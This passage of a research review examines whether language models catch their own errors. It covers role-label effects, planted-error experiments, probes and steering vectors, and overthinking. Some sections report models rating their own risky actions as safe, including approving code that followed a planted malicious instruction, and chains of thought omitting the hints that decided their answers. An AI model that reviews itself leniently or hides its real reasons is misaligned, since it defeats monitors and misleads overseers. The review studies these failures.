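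*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in dialogues where models use software tools. Twelve models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. But users and assistants make different kinds of errors in such dialogues, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the label.

### One wrong product in five conditions

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied agents, models that work on a task over several turns and write their intermediate reasoning in blocks marked as thoughts. They tested nine models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle, in 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each. Each test went as follows:

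1. The model works on a problem, and the researchers keep its reasoning.
2. They insert a wrong claim as a new thought, for instance 5 × 16 = 96. The correct product is 80.
3. The model continues for two turns with no instruction to check. The researchers keep the problem only if the model fails to correct the claim.
4. They add a copy of the claim outside the model's thoughts, or no copy, and tell the model to audit its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it before answering.
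5. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, decides whether the response explicitly identifies the claim as wrong.

The audit instruction is the same in all five conditions. A program also checks that each copy of the claim matches the original by comparing their SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers rerun any trial in which the hashes differ. A change in the claim's wording therefore cannot explain the results.

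Without a copy, the 96 appears only in the model's thoughts, and the model typically reworks the problem, gets the right answer and never mentions the 96. In the user condition, the model receives a message that contains only "5 × 16 = 96", or, in a variant, the same message with "Wait" in front. In the tool condition, the product is made to look as if a calculator returned it. In the memory condition, a system message contains the product inside tags that label it as a memory. The model then has a source to refer to, and can write that the memory gives 96, which is incorrect.

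The table shows how often the two largest open models flagged the wrong claim in the arithmetic problems, and how often their final answers were right.

| Copy of the wrong claim | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: right answer | Llama 3.3 70B: flagged | Llama 3.3 70B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User message with "Wait" | 40.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
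| User message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| System message labelled as memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

At least one kind of copy significantly increased flagging in 10 of the 12 combinations. In those ten, the best placement added 23 to 93 percentage points, or 7 to 28 of the 30 problems. The increase remained significant in nine combinations after Chen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Flagging increased most for Llama on puzzles about the order of five items, where the model cannot check a claim with one quick calculation.

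### How much the label explains

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models fail to correct themselves largely because of how the claims are labelled, not because they are unable to. Their evidence against inability is good for these problems. Even without a copy, the two models got 70–77% of the final answers right, so they could usually do the arithmetic. Repetition does not explain the gain either. Qwen flagged 23.3% of the claims when the second copy was inside its thoughts, against 70% with the memory label. A general warning that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong reduced Qwen's flagging to zero.

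The evidence that the role itself matters is weaker. Putting the claim in plain brackets or unlabelled tags, with no new role, raised Qwen's rate from 16.7% to 33–40%, so nearly half of the 53-point gain came from setting the claim apart. Moving the claim to a system message labelled as memory added the other 30 points, but this introduced both a new role and a meaningful word. When the tags in the system message contained the nonsense word "xqzy", the rate was 30%, no better than with brackets, compared with 63.3% when they contained "retrieved". For Qwen, the meaning of the tag seems to have mattered more than the system role.

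Llama's results also count against a simple division between a model's own claims and external ones. A calculator result is as external as a memory, yet Llama flagged only one of the 30 claims when they were presented as calculator results. Chen and colleagues think the missing factor is "addressability", the model's ability to treat a claim as a separate object that it can name and reject. This explanation fits the bracket results better than one based on the role label.

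The gain also depends on the wording of the audit instruction. Chen and colleagues tried five wordings on Qwen, and the benefit of the memory label ranged from 7 to 53 points. The smallest gain came with an instruction to point out wrong values "by name". They suggest that this wording raised the baseline, to 33.3%, and left less room for improvement. But there was still plenty of room, since the memory condition reached only 40%.

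A larger gap in the evidence is that every relabelled claim was false, so a model that disputed everything labelled as a memory would have scored 100%. The experiment measures something like a true negative rate but no true positive rate, and Chen and colleagues say the next step is to measure the rate of false corrections. The researchers also kept only problems on which the model had already let the error pass, so the gains do not show how common such failures are.

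Flagging more errors did not reliably lead to more correct answers. In the eight comparisons for Qwen and Llama, final accuracy changed by between −13 and +17 points, and no change was significant. With the memory label, Llama flagged the most errors but gave the fewest correct answers. The drop was four problems out of 30 and may be due to chance, though Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to a replacement value sometimes chooses a wrong one. Relabelling can make an error visible to someone who reads the log, but it has not reliably improved the model's answers, which is what Huang and colleagues measured.

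Tsui's experiment, by contrast, found large differences in final accuracy, which may be due to the set-up. Its models had a complete wrong answer in their reply and no instruction to check it, while Chen and colleagues asked for an audit and a final answer in every condition.

Both experiments found a smaller gap in reasoning models. In Tsui's tests, these models' blind spot was small and sometimes negative. In the arithmetic test, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the errors without a copy, and no placement gave it a significant gain. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the error in all 57 of its trials. However, Qwen3-30B started at 53.3% with reasoning on and still gained 30 points from the memory label.

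### Training data and commitment

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for chat models rarely leave in a mistake and its correction. In five collections of such data, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 of these words in one and 170 in the other.

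To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76%, although more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths. On GSM8K-SC, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. Its accuracy on errors in user messages fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the gap's narrowing.

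The training and labelling explanations are compatible, since training may teach a model to treat the roles differently. Tsui found that the internal activations of two small models differed in a consistent direction depending on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activations towards the user side, without changing the text, raised Llama's recovery rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

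"Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way. Chen and colleagues call the word incidental because adding it to a user's message did not make the model flag the claim there more often, but that claim was already outside the model's thoughts. In Tsui's test, "Wait" worked while the error stayed in the model's own reply, so a change of role cannot explain the effect.

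Another possible cause is commitment to an earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to choose again. Before the second choice, the model received either no advice or advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and it received no advice.

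When the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one on an easy task about even numbers, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not merely copying. It also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory would justify. A model can therefore keep an answer when it simply reviews it again, but abandon it when a prompt implies that it is wrong.

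### Review in a fresh context

The simplest practical response is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for a review there, so that the model reads it in a user's message, without the discussion that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this on ten models that rated their own code and actions. The chance that a working piece of code got a higher rating than a broken one was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the request followed the model's own turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

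Models also rated actions as safer when the actions appeared in their own previous turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was in its own previous turn. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

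Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated work they had produced themselves. The bias often disappeared when the researchers put another model's work in the assistant's turn. A developer who tests a self-review system on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will work in use.

Better ratings do not guarantee that a fresh review finds more errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors across 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of reported errors that were real and the share of planted errors found. Fresh reviews scored 28.6%, a single review in the original conversation 27.1%, and a second review there 21.7%. Only the fresh reviews' advantage over the second review was statistically reliable, and even that comparison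 is imperfect because the model wrote its fresh reviews in English and the others in Korean.

Using a different model as the reviewer may help more than starting a new conversation. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers detected the most errors but rejected 35% of the correct answers. Their accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but raised accuracy, and 43% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 15% for self-review. Self-review did little harm mainly because the original model ignored 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections.

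### Relabelling as a diagnostic

Chen and colleagues warn against using role labels as a defence. They planted wrong claims in problems that a model had solved correctly and counted how often it adopted them. Qwen2.5-72B adopted about 83% of the claims placed in its own thoughts but at most 3.3% of those placed in external messages. When they added one sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70%.

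Relabelling also requires knowing which claim to relabel. Chen and colleagues knew where the errors were because they had planted them. In ordinary use, another system would have to pick out the suspect steps, and Tyen and colleagues found that models often fail at this. Chen and colleagues suggest using steps on which repeated attempts disagree, or steps that fail a tool's check, as candidates, but they have not tested the combined system.

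## Correct answers after uncorrected errors

A reasoning model writes a chain and then a response that usually sets out the solution again for the user, and the two can disagree. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in chains and found that models often carried the error through to the end of the chain and then gave the correct answer in the response. They attribute this to a hidden ability to detect mistakes, but their evidence for that explanation is weaker than their strong evidence for the behaviour.

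### A $20 chain and an $18 answer

The experiment has three steps:

1. GPT-5 receives a question with its correct answer. It writes the opening of a chain that contains an arithmetic error, and stops right after the error.
2. The researchers place this opening at the start of the tested model's chain. The model continues the chain, closes it and writes its response.
3. A small checking model compares the chain's conclusion with the correct answer, and separately compares the final answer with it.

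In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening miscounts the eggs she uses as 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, continued with 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and 10 × $2 = $20. Its response then recalculated the sum as 3 + 4 = 7, subtracted to get nine eggs and gave the correct answer, $18. Neither the continuation nor the response mentions that the $20 was wrong. "Hidden" therefore refers only to this missing acknowledgement, since the corrected sum is visible in the response.

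Phan and colleagues planted one error per question in GSM8K and in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, to make GSM8K-Error and MATH500-Error. On GSM8K-Error, three R1 models of different sizes gave the right answer after a wrong chain in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error openly in the chain in fewer than 6%. On MATH500-Error, they gave the right answer after a wrong chain in 41–59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly far more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K-Error and 81.9% on MATH500-Error. It gave the right answer after a wrong chain in another 20.1% of GSM8K-Error cases.

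Without planted errors, at most 1.9% of all questions had a wrong chain followed by a right answer, but most questions had correct chains. R1-8B's chain was wrong on 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and on 1.9% of questions the chain was wrong but the answer was right, so it recovered from about one wrong chain in nine. Across the four models on GSM8K, 5–11% of wrong chains led to a right answer, far below the rates for planted errors. This is probably because the models could easily do the sums that GPT-5 got wrong on purpose, whereas when a model makes its own error, it often can't solve the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports a search for silent corrections in natural chains, which found them only where the model had probably seen the question in training.

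Yee, Li and colleagues had already found something very similar in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), though Phan and colleagues believed that no one had documented the behaviour before. Yee's team changed a number in a correct chain and read the continuations by hand, separating open corrections from silent ones. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. The larger errors led to more open corrections and fewer silent ones in GPT-4, but mainly to more silent corrections in the other two models. All three made more open corrections when told to notice and fix any mistakes.

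### Memory or a second attempt

GSM8K is public, so a model that had seen the problem about Janet's ducks in training might have memorised the answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. In one rewrite, Carlos collects 30 oranges, keeps six for his family, juices eight and sells the rest for $1 each. The models still gave the right answer after a wrong chain on 49–72% of the rewritten problems, so memorised answers cannot explain most of the effect.

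A model might also ignore its chain and solve the problem from scratch in the response. The researchers tested this by removing the question, leaving only the chain, and by forcing the response to begin "Based on my thinking above". They also tried adding "Wait" after the error and closing the chain immediately after it. The table shows how often each model gave a right answer after a wrong chain on GSM8K-Error.

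| Model | Standard test | Question removed | Forced opening phrase | "Wait" added | Chain closed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 80.5% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 21.8% | 67.3% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 31.5% | 77.6% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 30.3% | 80.1% |

The "Wait" figures are low because the models more often fixed the error within the chain, and a fix made there doesn't count as a silent correction.

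Phan and colleagues conclude from the first two variants that the models do not just ignore the chain. But removing the question leaves its facts in the chain. Janet's chain still contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the $2 price, and the response adds three and four again. With the forced opening phrase, the response also redoes the sum. These results fit a simpler account in which the model takes the facts from wherever they appear and solves the problem again. The results with the chain closed early also fit this account, since the response had to do nearly all the work and was right in 67–81% of cases.

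A model's second attempt can succeed even if the model did not detect that its first one failed. Phan and colleagues therefore looked inside the models for signs that they had detected the failure.

### Probes and the critique vector

As a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers that later layers use. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads an activation h:

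f(h) = Wh + b

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b until the probe gives the correct class the higher score. If the probe then classifies new examples well, the activations contain information about the class in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

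Phan and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same GSM8K training questions. Both runs reached the right answer, but the chain was right in the normal run and wrong in the planted run. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of the response and trained probes on these averages to tell the two kinds of run apart. At the best layers, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on both GSM8K and MATH500.

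The critique vector v is the average difference between the paired runs over N questions q:

v = (1/N) Σ [h_planted(q) − h_normal(q)]

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 5) in planted runs and (1, 5) in normal ones. The vector would then be (2, 0). Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α moves the activations towards those of the planted runs, and a negative α moves them away. To see what the vector might represent, the researchers passed it through the model's output layer and looked at which words scored highest. These included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually" for R1-32B.

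### What steering changes

The researchers tested steering on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the first error, and on the PaLM 2 chains that Tyen and colleagues marked. With α = 1, all four models became more accurate at locating the error or reporting that there was none, gaining 1.8–2.5 percentage points on ProcessBench and 1.3–7.3 points on the PaLM 2 chains. With α = −1, accuracy fell by 1.5–5.1 points across the two sets. Steering with the model's own representation of the word "wrong" had small and inconsistent effects.

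In one ProcessBench problem, Gerald earns $30 a day and works for an entire week, but the solution assumes he works five days. R1-32B accepted the solution without steering, but with positive steering it flagged the assumption because a week has seven days. Steering sometimes also made models, notably Qwen3-4B, reject more correct solutions, although overall accuracy still rose.

Steering had a larger effect on recovery from planted errors. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K-Error rose from 77% to nearly 90% with positive steering and fell to just over 50% with negative steering.

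On ordinary problems, positive steering produced less consistent gains than Phan and colleagues describe. Across four models and four benchmarks, it raised accuracy in seven of the 16 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. Several of the gains were on AIME, where one extra correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points. Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on GSM8K from a baseline of 57.7%, but the paper elsewhere reports 96% for the same model on GSM8K without planted errors. Until that difference is explained, the comparison is hard to interpret.

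### Critique or a trace of the planted error

Unlike normal runs, planted runs contain a wrong chain of reasoning, and the model has departed from that chain's conclusion. The critique vector combines both differences, so it could represent critique, the presence of a corrupted chain, or both.

Phan and colleagues tried to separate these by applying their original probe to planted runs in which the final answer was also wrong. The probe put 64–68% of these unrecovered runs in the same class as the recovered runs, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that did recover. They consider the lower figure close to the 50% expected by chance, and take this as evidence that the probe detects recovery.

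The probe had learned to separate planted runs from normal ones almost perfectly, so if it detected only recovery, it would have classed nearly all the unrecovered runs as normal. Instead, it grouped about two thirds of them with the recovered runs, which suggests that it responds largely to the corrupted chain. The right baseline for that share is therefore near zero, not the 50% of a coin toss. When the researchers removed the question, the share ranged from 34% for R1-32B to 68% for Qwen3-4B.

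They also trained a new probe to tell recovered runs from unrecovered ones, both with a planted error. Its AUROC was 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86–0.96 on MATH500, which is better evidence that recovery has its own internal signature. However, the activations came from the response, where the model was already correcting the sum or repeating the mistake, so the probe may have picked up a disagreement between the response and the chain. Its accuracy cannot show that the model detected the error before recalculating. The critique vector still comes from the comparison with normal runs, not from this probe. Subtracting the activations of unrecovered runs from those of recovered ones would give a cleaner vector to test.

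The steering results suggest that the vector represents more than planted errors, because it also helped models find errors that no one had planted. Other attempts to use internal signals of error have been less successful. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a chain had led to a wrong answer. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. A probe using only the first step's activations reached 0.79, while a classifier using only that step's text reached 0.59.

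None of the four ways Yuan and colleagues used the signal helped much. Steering raised accuracy by at most four points, and asking the model to try again lowered it by three. When they sampled 12 chains per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, choosing by probe score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Part of the high AUROC may reflect problem difficulty, which helps predict errors across problems but not choose between chains for the same problem. Wrong chains did have higher error scores than right ones on the same problem, but the difference was modest.

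*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled arithmetic task. Probes could decode correctness from the activations, but steering brought no consistent improvement. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), lowering a model's confidence after it had proposed an answer slightly increased recovery from wrong answers, but steering confidence barely changed net accuracy. Finding information about an error in a model's activations therefore doesn't necessarily provide an easy way to fix it.

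### What a judge can infer from the chain

Janet's chain leads to $20, so it cannot explain how the model arrived at $18. A judge that treats the chain as a record of how the model reached its answer would be wrong here, even if it graded every step correctly. Experiments since 2023 have shown that a chain is incomplete evidence of how an answer arose.

In an early test, Turpin and colleagues put biased examples in the prompt, such as ones whose correct options followed a pattern. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) recount in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the model gave the answer the bias favoured, but its chain gave a different explanation and did not mention the bias. Lanham and colleagues then tested more directly whether the answer depended on the chain. They cut chains short or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, then checked whether the final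 answer changed. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When a planted step changed the 24% to 20%, the chain arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and the model's answer changed from 7.2% to 4.67%.

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without the chain. This fits the silent corrections of R1 models, which were more common on the easier GSM8K-Error than on MATH500-Error. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, so their tests can rule out some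 kinds of unfaithfulness but cannot show that a chain is faithful.

Reasoning models write much longer chains, but these can also leave out what decided the answer. In 2025, a team led by Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of chains acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the responses did, so a judge that reads only the response would miss many influences that are visible in the chain.

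Whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint is an imperfect measure of its faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that checks for particular words can mislead when a chain mentions a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a different kind of faithfulness, whether a summary reports what its source claims. They gave models pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which either agreed or conflicted with what the model had learned. Every aligned model misreported the conflicting claims more often than the agreeing ones, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step before answering increased its gap from 26 to 41 points. When GPT-4o changed a claim,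 its chain most often discussed structure or style without mentioning the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often argued in its chain that the source was misinformation, then declined to report it. In both cases, a judge needs to compare the summary with the source, because the reasoning can look responsible even when the summary is wrong.

For arithmetic, a judge can compare the chain's conclusion with the final answer, without needing an answer key. This would catch the mismatch between $20 and $18, but not a false step in a chain whose conclusion is also right. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found such steps in 24 of 237 solutions to hard physics questions. None of the errors were planted. In eight of the 24, the model repaired the error or made it in a line of reasoning it later dropped. In 14, the error did not affect the requested answer. Only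 the other two reached the right answer without a valid argument for it.

Giving judges the correct answer did not help them find errors in solutions that reached that answer. Across eight judges, it raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with right answers, the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3).

Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the judges that each faulty solution's wrong answer was correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, although the reasoning had not changed. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best judge when given no answer, flagged 83% of the faulty solutions in that condition but only 19% when given the false answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore recommend also testing judges without the answer, and reporting results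 separately for solutions with right and wrong answers.

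## Reasoning past the correct answer

A chain can also reach the right answer and then end with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking. They calculate that models which reason about images would be nearly 10 percentage points more accurate if each chain stopped at the right moment. But they use the correct answers to choose that moment, and the loss from overthinking was much smaller in a stricter test on maths problems.

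### Cutting a chain after every step

To find out when a model could first have answered correctly, Caldarella and colleagues use this procedure:

1. The model writes a full chain, and a program splits it into steps at the line breaks.
2. The program keeps only the opening part of the chain, called a prefix. It adds a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer" and opens an answer box.
3. The model fills in the box. A small language model extracts the answer, and the program compares it with the correct one.
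4. The program repeats this for every prefix, from no steps at all to the full chain.

The first correct prefix is the shortest prefix of a chain of reasoning that produces a right answer, and any reasoning after it is overthinking. Overthinking is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if the final answer is wrong.

Take the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm again, and suppose the forced answers run wrong, right, right, wrong.

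| Last step kept | Forced answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 cm | Wrong |
| 1. The hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm. | 30 cm | Right |
| 2. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. | 30 cm | Right |
| 3. Wait, the hypotenuse spans both legs, so it is 17 cm and the perimeter is 34 cm. | 34 cm | Wrong |

The first correct prefix ends after step 1, although the chain has not yet stated the perimeter. Step 3 is a self-defeating step, which makes the overthinking harmful. If step 3 had only confirmed the 30 cm, the overthinking would have been verbose. A chain whose answers ran wrong, right, wrong, right would also count as verbose, because the measure depends only on whether the model was ever right and whether it finished right.

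The harmful-overthinking rate, H, is the share of all questions with a correct prefix but a wrong final answer. Every question that the model gets right at some point either ends right or adds to H, so

accuracy with ideal stopping = ordinary accuracy + H

For example, the model VL-Rethinker scored 83.6% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and its harmful-overthinking rate (H) was 7.1%. Stopping at the first correct prefix would raise its score to 90.7%. That gain is the same quantity as H, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

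### The gains from ideal stopping

Caldarella and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions about images. The gain ranged from 3.9 points for DualMind-VLM on AI2D to more than 20 for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of illustrated maths problems. On average, it exceeded the gain from training the models to reason. Many questions needed no chain of reasoning. VL-Rethinker scored 82.4% on AI2D without one, only 1.2 points below its usual result.

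They found the same pattern in two text-only reasoning models. The table shows the percentage accuracy and average number of steps.

| Model and questions | No chain | Full chain | Ideal stopping | Steps, full chain | Steps, ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 372.5 | 29.9 |
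| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 514.2 | 144.9 |

These gains of 20 to 33 points are larger than most of the gains on images. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and its chains gave the models hundreds of chances to produce the right answer.

### How the chains went wrong

To find the causes, Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 harmful chains from the image tests. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared each full chain with its last correct prefix and labelled the main error made after that prefix. In one chain, the model correctly counted six bricks, then claimed that two were missing and answered five, which the judge would label a visual error. A calculation error changed a correct angle of 65° to 61°. In a logical error, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring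 would increase.

Calculation errors were not the largest category for any model on any benchmark. Logical errors made up 49–71% of the cases on MathVerse, another set of illustrated maths problems. Visual errors were the most common type for most models on MMStar, a general image benchmark, and reached 74% for one model on MathVision.

The logical category is loose because it includes any change of answer that no new evidence justifies. The judge also had to pick one of the three labels even in doubtful cases. If the model had first reached the right answer by a lucky guess, it had no correct argument to abandon, but the judge would still have labelled an error.

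In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different trigger for excessive reflection. A model guesses an answer as soon as it reads the question, and it tends to keep reconsidering when its reasoning contradicts that guess.

### Lucky guesses

Because the answer key determines the stopping point, any prefix that happens to produce the right answer counts as knowledge. Suppose a model guessed independently among four options at ten prefixes, the last of which was the full chain. The chance of at least one right answer would be

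1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The model would end on the correct answer only 25% of the time, so the method would report a harmful-overthinking rate of 69% even though the model was only guessing. Real forced answers vary less than this because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, but the measure still cannot distinguish abandoning a correct guess from abandoning a solution the model had worked out.

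Caldarella and colleagues reply that random fluctuation should produce the most harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest, but they found less of it there. Among questions that the models solved at some point, the rate was 0.11 for multiple-choice questions and 0.24 for free-form ones.

This is a good reply to the claim that blind guessing explains the whole effect, since a model seldom guesses a free-form answer by chance. But it doesn't show how much luck contributes to either figure. The two groups contain different questions, and harder questions tend to produce longer chains with more prefixes to try. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, even 372 independent random guesses would include the right one 31% of the time. A model that alternates between two plausible results would reach the right one much sooner.

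A single lucky answer matters less if the model answers several times at each cut. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 answers per cut from six text models, with 16 chains for each of 963 questions. They compared accuracy at the best cut of each chain with accuracy at its end. The average loss was 9.0 points, but it varied widely:

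| Questions | Loss from the best cut to the end (points) |
|---|---|
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.4 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 4.9 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 1.8 |

Here the multiple-choice set had the largest loss, which is the opposite of the pattern Caldarella and colleagues base their reply on. Some of that loss may be luck, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A model that guessed among four options would average about 42% at the best of ten cuts and 25% at the end, so it would appear to lose 17 points. The programming result is harder to explain this way.

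Guan and colleagues also calculated accuracy if all 16 chains for a question had the same token limit. With the best limit for each question, accuracy would be about 76%, compared with 72% for full chains and 81% when each chain has its own stopping point. Chance can raise accuracy less under a shared limit, but a shared limit also ignores real differences between chains.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, selected cases regardless of how they ended. They forced an answer every 512 tokens in chains that a small DeepSeek-R1 model wrote for MATH problems. From each chain that produced a correct answer in its first 2,048 tokens, they took the first point where it did so. This gave 379 points, and they sampled four new continuations from each.

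Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2), from 100% to 96.4%. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Harmful overthinking does occur, then, but it was rare for this model on these problems. The number of harmful cases found also depends on how often the chains are checked. In a separate set of 240 chains, checking every 512 tokens found five harmful cases and checking every 256 found seven. Caldarella and colleagues checked at every line break.

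A forced answer can also be a poor predictor of a chain's final answer. At 90 of these points, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a wrong answer and a false remark that the reasoning contained an error. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32% of the time. When the model continued reasoning instead, its final answer was right 94% of the time, almost as often as without the remark.

### Answers the model writes unprompted

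Researchers can also study overthinking by looking only at answers that a model writes in its chain without being forced. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of its marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues treated the text between each of these answers and the next as a reflection.

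More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Final answers were still 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, so reflection corrected more answers than it made wrong. Reflection used 17% to 48% of all tokens for this small gain. Always stopping at the first written answer would have lost the gain, and ideal stopping avoids that loss only because it waits for a correct answer.

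*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier disagreement about whether reflection prevents failures or is mostly superficial. Kang and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they used reflections as training data. Models trained on chains with six written answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on chains that stopped at the first answer. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Training on more examples of successful correction did not make models better at correcting themselves.

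Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, examined how models lose right answers. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B limits of 500 to 16,000 tokens on AIME problems, then read 80 randomly chosen cases in which a higher limit had changed a right answer to a wrong one. They sorted the cases by hand:

- In 54 cases (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. It correctly answered one counting problem with 220, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198.
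- In 16 cases (20%), it tried another method and made a mistake. For one number theory problem, it switched to a valid alternative and slipped in the arithmetic.
- In 10 cases (12.5%), the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

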